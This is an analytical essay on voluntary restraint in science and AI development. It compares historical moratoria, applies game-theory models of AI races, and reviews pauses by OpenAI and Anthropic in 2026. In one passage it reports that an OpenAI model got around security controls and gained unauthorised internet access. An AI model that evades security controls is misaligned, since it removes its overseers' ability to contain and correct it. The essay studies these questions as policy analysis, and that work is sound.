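The institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI developers did not sign. No government had imposed the ban by early October 2026, and developers continued to train more capable models.

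Berg's committee and the influenza researchers announced what they themselves would do. Most people who signed the AI letters had no model to stop training, so they were supporting restraint rather than practicing it. Employees of AI developers, who wrote their own letter in July 2026, are at least closer to the decision to stop training.

### What the cases can show

| Case | Who had to hold back | Duration | Monitoring | Sanctions | Outcome |
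|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Weeks | None | None | Joliot's team published |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists, through journal editors | Until government secrecy took over | A committee read papers | No publication | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists worldwide | About 7 months | No formal system | Colleagues' disapproval | Held; rules followed |
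| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen specialists | About a year | No formal system | Colleagues' disapproval | Held; work resumed |
| Edited embryos, from 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | No fixed end | Weak | Prison for He, afterwards | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Few laboratories now, perhaps many later | No fixed end | Some, through funders | Loss of funding | No known attempt |
| AI letter, 2023 | A handful of developers | 6 months proposed | None created | None | No pause announced |
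| AI statement, 2025 | All developers | No fixed end | None created | None created | No ban |

The cases show that scientists can give up promising work for a time without a government forcing them to, and that a widely shared norm does not guarantee that everyone will comply. We cannot infer from them how often moratoria work. Three of the five scientific attempts with a clear outcome held, but even if these were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

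Famous moratoria are not a random sample of those proposed, and many proposals may have died before anybody recorded them. Successes are also hard to confirm, since a biologist who broke the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments would have had good reason to hide it. The world learned about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies mainly because he wanted it to.

The table also does not show why some pauses held. Those pauses were mostly short, but they also involved people who knew one another, and each had a clear prospect of ending. Any of these might be the reason.

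The people who proceeded in 1939 and 2018 were scientists, so those failures do not fit the claim that scientists can restrain themselves where companies cannot. The AI letters do fit it. Competition for credit and funding influenced Joliot's team much as competition for customers influences a company. The recombinant-DNA pause came before there was much of an industry to resist it. Herbert Boyer, a member of Berg's committee, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar.

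Companies have also held back. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its facial recognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until there was a national law, and IBM left the business. But facial recognition was a small part of what these companies sold, and police could still buy it from other companies, such as Clearview AI.

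Restraint in these cases seems to depend more on what an actor loses by waiting than on whether the actor is a scientist or a businessman. Breit's committee protected authors' claims to priority, and a short pause that everyone observes barely changes which scientists are ahead. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and investors for good. Restraint will therefore often be harder for companies, but scientists may also find it harder to leave mirror life alone if someone finds a profitable use for it.

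## Which of these games AI developers are playing

AI developers can show restraint in several ways, and each may be a different game. The table lists four.

| Act | What a developer may lose by yielding | How many must yield |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety method | Rivals get the method for nothing | One |
| Revealing a danger | Its reputation, and perhaps its freedom from stricter rules | One that knows of the danger |
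| Slowing the frontier | Customers, investors and perhaps the lead | Several or all of the leaders, and eventually their followers |
| Keeping a dangerous capability out of the world | Whatever the capability would have earned | Everyone able to build it |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, also uses different games for different situations. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

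### When one developer is enough

Once a developer publishes a safety method, others can adopt it, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If each developer would rather a rival did the work, they face a volunteer's dilemma. But Amodei also says that some people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If publishing a method attracts enough good staff, the developer loses nothing overall by doing it, and there is no dilemma. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, so it needs independent support.

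Sometimes a developer can discover a danger only by releasing a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may then wait to learn from a rival's experience. The volunteer is the firm that releases first, and firms delay a risky product because each hopes another will volunteer. In the same model, firms can also release products too early because the first firm to release gains an advantage.

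### Who must slow down, and for how long

The number of developers that must slow down depends partly on where the danger comes from. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger depends on how far the most capable AI has moved ahead of safety research. If several developers are tied for the lead, all of them must slow down, because any one that carries on will keep making the most capable AI more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that every developer's research adds to the danger, so each one that slows down helps. In its example with three developers, if only one adopts the best common pace, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together.

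There is no agreed list of frontier developers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a race between "around a handful of companies." Gan's three developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, which leaves five American developers. Three to five is therefore a reasonable range for the number of American developers at or near the frontier, though signing an agreement does not show how close a company is to the lead.

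A long slowdown would also need Chinese developers to take part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If that gap still holds and Chinese developers keep up their pace, they would reach the Americans' stopping point after about seven months. A three-month pause would then need only the American leaders, unlike a two-year one. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because developers may have more capable models that they have not released. Fudenberg and Koh show that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a developer can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

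Over time, more developers become able to build a given capability. The number of people who can use it may jump if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Keeping a capability out of the world is therefore easiest while only a few developers are close to building it.

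Even an agreement that everyone must join may be feasible if each player gives up little by yielding. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes how Amodei ranks several possible agreements between governments by difficulty. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. A country gives up little by accepting a ban on obviously dangerous uses, but it could give up a great deal by agreeing to slow down or pause.

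### Which beliefs lead to which game

People who disagree about which game AI developers are playing often disagree about how dangerous the race is and how much the winner would gain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple model with two sides. If neither races, both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, both sides lose D. When both race, each is equally likely to win.

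Let d be the chance that the winner loses control. A side whose rival yields gets 0 by yielding too, and (1 − d)W − dD on average by racing. It should therefore yield if

d > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when developers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, and a stag hunt when they put it above 10%. So the game can be a stag hunt even if developers think catastrophe is unlikely, as long as they think it would be bad enough.

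This model never produces chicken, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. A side whose rival is already racing might as well join in and have an even chance of winning. But if both sides cut corners to stay ahead, the danger may rise from d₁ with one racer to d₂ with two. Yielding to a racing rival is then better if

(d₂ − d₁)D > (1 − d₁)W.

The table gives examples with W = 1 and D = 9.

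| Danger if one races | Danger if both race | Best reply if the rival yields | Best reply if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Hold out | Hold out | No shared danger |
| 5% | 10% | Hold out | Hold out | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | Hold out | Yield | Chicken |
| 20% | 25% | Yield | Hold out | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 40% | Yield | Yield | Both yield without any agreement |

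The game is chicken only if the second racer more than doubles the danger. This might be true if AI is fairly safe when one careful developer builds it and becomes dangerous mainly because of competition. If the danger comes from the technology itself, the game is more likely to be a stag hunt.

### The case for each reading

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual description of the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes companies that each spend less on safety in order to move faster. They end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, has the game in its title, although its model also allows for a stag hunt, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026),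 in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. A state that raced could provoke a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If six players all had to hold back, each would need to be about 64% confident in each of the other five.

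However, restraint requires much more trust in another of their examples. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad for the United States, it should build. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% confident that China would too. So we can't tell whether an agreement is possible just from knowing that the race is a stag hunt. The argument is also about states, and a company does not risk invasion if a rival gets ahead.

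Roussel and colleagues find that the game can change with the size of the leader's advantage. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and vary how bad it would be. When two states are almost level, fear of losing the race can make both continue. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that followers are less willing to hold back, because human participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

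Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. If she is right, developers may be racing by mistake, and better information could help more than a treaty. At the other extreme, someone who sees no shared danger has no reason to want restraint.

Few people explicitly describe the race between AI companies as chicken. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. According to Business Standard, one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." If Gao is right, slowing frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, not chicken.

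His statement isn't conclusive, because a player in chicken who is willing to yield has a reason to hide it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he currently believes it can be done, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes its promises to delay depend on its competitors.

### Why fear of catastrophe may not produce a volunteer

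In a volunteer's dilemma, the chance of failure is always below the cost ratio r, and r would be tiny for developers that expected a catastrophic loss. So if developers expect such losses and still race, the volunteer's dilemma cannot fully explain why they do.

One possibility is that a single developer can't lower the risk enough to justify yielding. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms may race even when they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a catastrophe would hurt a developer a hundred times as much as yielding, but yielding alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. On average, yielding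 would then spare the developer only half as much harm as it causes, so the developer does better to hold out.

Doubt about the danger has the same effect. In this example, a developer that thought the risk was only half a percent would not restrain itself, even if its restraint alone would remove all the risk.

A third explanation is that most of the loss would fall on outsiders. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, even if the catastrophe kills millions. In Gan's example, half of a developer's expected value comes from its chance of winning the race. Yielding would lose it that half, while a catastrophe would take everything, so its cost ratio is about one half even if yielding were certain to prevent the catastrophe. In a volunteer's dilemma with three such developers, there is a 35% chance that none of them yields. *The Suicide Region* (2025) similarly concludes that only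 making developers bear the cost of ruin can halt the race.

This third explanation assumes that executives think only about their companies. But they and their families could also die in a catastrophe, which would make r small again for any executive who took the danger seriously. Any explanation of why executives continue therefore has to include doubt about the danger or about whether stopping alone would help.

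### Models of a growing number of developers

Gan calculates what happens when more developers compete. The period he studies begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

| Developers | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
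| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With more developers, each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates but still gets the full benefit of arriving earlier. Each also has more rivals to take the prize from. This incentive differs from the group-size paradox, in which players hold out because they hope somebody else will yield.

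These numbers are not forecasts. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three developers would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. Gan therefore assumes that three developers race and calculates how two, four or five would differ. The numbers also depend on the assumption that adding a developer adds no danger if everyone's pace stays the same. If each developer brings its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers.

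Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. But they do not study more than two firms, and they assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play an AI race in groups of three to five. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size. However, some models had trouble keeping track of the game, and only the winner risked a setback from its own unsafe choices, so the players shared no danger. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about restraint when players face a common catastrophe.

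The models disagree about whether one developer's restraint encourages others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and find that more firms put more of it into speed. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize for winning is worth more than

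n(n − 2)

times what each developer would keep without it. This multiple is 3 for three developers, 15 for five and 24 for six. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up, as players do in chicken when they expect somebody else to yield. On Gan's assumptions, a developer that hopes to lead by example is therefore more likely to have the opposite effect as the field becomes more crowded.

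## Voluntary restraint by AI developers in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training and some releases without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Their decisions give some idea of what a developer loses by holding back and how others respond, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### From July to September

In July, employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the American government to act, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains, but did not commit anybody to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to press coverage that The AI Daily Brief collected. The endorsement required little of them, because the government would have to act first. Days earlier, OpenAI had joined most large technology companies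 in asking the administration to protect open-source AI, which can help new developers catch up. Anthropic did not sign that letter.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's own safety rules then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

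OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited a security incident during a July test as a second reason for caution. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra in early September.

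OpenAI did not make this pause conditional on what anyone else did. Altman thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but wrote that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had also halted some work that summer, stopping external tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

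In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
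- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would help outsiders check whether a developer had slowed down but doesn't itself slow anything down. Amodei noted that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support.

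Altman replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. In August, journalists had contrasted Meta with OpenAI, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

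Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

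The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Amodei, it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The signatories accepted these obligations together, so none had to fear accepting them alone. But the accord is voluntary, and a company gives up far less by hiring an auditor than by delaying a model.

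### The announcements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei wrote that since September Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas incidents had prompted OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

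Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to safety and security projects. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse, but existing models remain available.

Anthropic's other new measure restricts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

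Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

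Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what currently binds OpenAI, since nobody has agreed on a threshold. But publishing the figures gives rivals information they would need for an agreement, and OpenAI did not wait for them to publish theirs.

### What the others did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google claims the last one ranks first on an index of coding ability. In China, Xiaomi released new open-weight models in September.

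These releases show that restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic did not halt the field, but not that anyone sped up to take advantage of it. A company usually starts training a model months before releasing it, so Google probably began work on at least some of these models before Amodei's first essay. If the pauses changed rivals' plans, the effects may not be visible until 2027.

Anthropic had invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks, which Anthropic did not do, would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made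 in about 21 months at the old rate.

| Act | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could check | Conditional on rivals? | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Little | No | Anthropic paused some training at about the same time |
| Anthropic's partial pauses, August | Several weeks of its riskier training | Little | No | OpenAI was already pausing |
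| Embedded evaluators, September | Staff time and some secrecy | A good deal, if the evaluators can report freely | No | OpenAI promised to match it |
| OpenAI's September pause | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Little | No | Anthropic delayed a model two months later |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue from a planned release | That the model was not on sale | No | Anthropic later paused general releases |
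| White House Accord | Controls and audits | Depends on what auditors publish | Signed jointly | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on one model | Possibly the start date, through evaluators | No | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks' use of each new model in some research | Possibly, through evaluators | No | Too early to tell |

The fifth column lists what happened next, which was not necessarily a response. For example, Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's, but nothing in Amodei's explanation suggests that he was responding to it.

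### Whether the delays were real

People outside a company cannot easily distinguish a safety pause from an ordinary change of schedule. The Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes internet users who made this point about OpenAI in August. Some asked what evidence could show that OpenAI had met its own safety requirements. Another wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly.

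Readers had similar doubts about Anthropic. A user called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training. Another user, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception.

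An employee or embedded evaluator could confirm that a training run had not started in November, but it would be harder to confirm that the run would have started then without safety concerns. A company may have several possible dates and may choose a later one for several reasons at once. Evaluators would need to see the original plan before the company announced the delay. The 14-day rule is easier to check because it prohibits specific actions for a fixed period.

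There is more evidence that OpenAI's pauses set it back. Meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and delayed research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models under observation. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the company had little reason to advertise delays in August. Its revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its growth, as 刘 notes.

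Some restrictions were in the developer's own commercial interest. OpenAI gave only a few partners access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it also saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Defenders would be less willing to buy a product that could also help attackers.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but this is only weak evidence that investors welcomed the decision, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks, other news may have moved the price, and any investors who already knew about the delay would have had no reason to react. The rise does count against the idea that markets always punish such announcements immediately.

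### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. The real loss is probably smaller, since a company can improve its existing models while it postpones the next one.

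But six weeks is very little compared with the time Amodei wants to gain. It is about an eighth of one year, the shorter of the two periods he mentioned in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström is even more dismissive of the 14-day rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

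Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can draw rivals towards better safety practices by competing at the frontier. Mowshowitz replies that this also draws them into a faster race. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. A short delay by the leader may therefore improve safety less than the leader's earlier progress harmed it, though nobody has measured either effect.

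### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress can accelerate faster than people can follow, and a wait gives them time to study each model before it helps build the next. He considers fully automated self-improvement dangerous for any company to attempt, but thinks today's models cannot manage it.

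A law would also remove much of the disadvantage of waiting alone. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. The difference may reflect how long he thinks one company can wait without falling too far behind rivals that are free to continue, although he also describes the shorter wait as a trial.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning is sound, so this rule alone would probably not cause the delay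 of a year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rule could still be useful if evaluators found a serious fault during the wait and had the power to extend it.

Others think the law would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for developers with "armies of lawyers" would let the incumbents shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would regulate it. The objection about competition applies more to the proposed testing and auditing requirements than to the waiting period. A small company far behind the frontier would not have to wait, and might catch up while the leaders waited. A newcomer close to the frontier would have to pay the full cost of compliance with less money than the incumbents have. In Gan's model, fewer developers would mean a slower race, so keeping newcomers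 out could make AI safer while giving more power to the companies that remain.

The most common objection is that slowing down helps China. The estimate by Gould and Bostock partly supports this. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a four-month delay would use up about one to two thirds of an American lead of six to twelve months. Critics who find the waiting period too weak and critics who fear losing to China can both accept this estimate, because they disagree about how much the lead is worth.

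Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to preserve its lead, including limits on exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees. Whether that is enough depends on how well the limits work and how much Chinese developers learn from American models. If they learn a lot, slower American progress would slow them down too.

Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, as calls for new restrictions grew. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas of regulation. Other developers may resist that, since they would have to follow several sets of rules.

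### How the record compares with the models

Leo Gao wrote in July that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The later pauses are consistent with this, because OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed only some work for a limited time and kept competing. But the pauses do show that developers will sometimes accept a small disadvantage without a promise from anyone else. Amodei attached no condition about rivals to the November delay, whereas Anthropic's February promises had included one.

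In a prisoner's dilemma, no developer would pause even this much. But a developer may have had its own reasons to pause, apart from any shared danger. A company whose models attack other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, and one whose model weights are stolen may lose its lead. If OpenAI or Anthropic gained more from better security than it lost from the delay, pausing was in its own interest and it faced no dilemma.

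Rivals' responses fit more than one game. Google carried on, as a player in chicken would, while Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI did, as a player in a stag hunt would. But Google may have been following an old schedule, and the summer's security incidents gave several companies the same reason for caution, so those that slowed down may well have been reacting to the incidents rather than to one another.

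It is also unclear whether the strongest player yielded. Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI and announced the longest delay of those with a stated length. But OpenAI paused first, although it was behind commercially and, in models of AI races, followers are often less willing to hold back. OpenAI's safety rules and the incidents at its laboratory may explain why it did so.

The simple games omit another reason a developer might not yield. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post by StanislavKrym, imagines a developer that thinks a fast race has an 80% chance of ending well if it wins, but only 60% if a rival does. That developer would believe that stopping alone makes the world less safe. Several developers could each believe this about themselves, and all of them would carry on even if none wanted to leave the sacrifice to somebody else. Embedded evaluators could help by giving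 each company better evidence about how careful its rivals are.

How much the pauses reduced the danger depends on its source. On Gan's assumptions, each delay helped a little. But if only the most capable AI matters, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the frontier could still advance all year even if three companies each stopped for six weeks at different times.

The events of 2026 cannot show whether adding developers makes restraint less likely. They cover one year and only a few companies, most of which were reacting to the same shocks. Nobody could observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have acted in the same circumstances with more or fewer rivals. Nobody knows how many developers needed to slow down, or for how long, so it is also unknown whether enough of them did, which is the basic outcome in the models.
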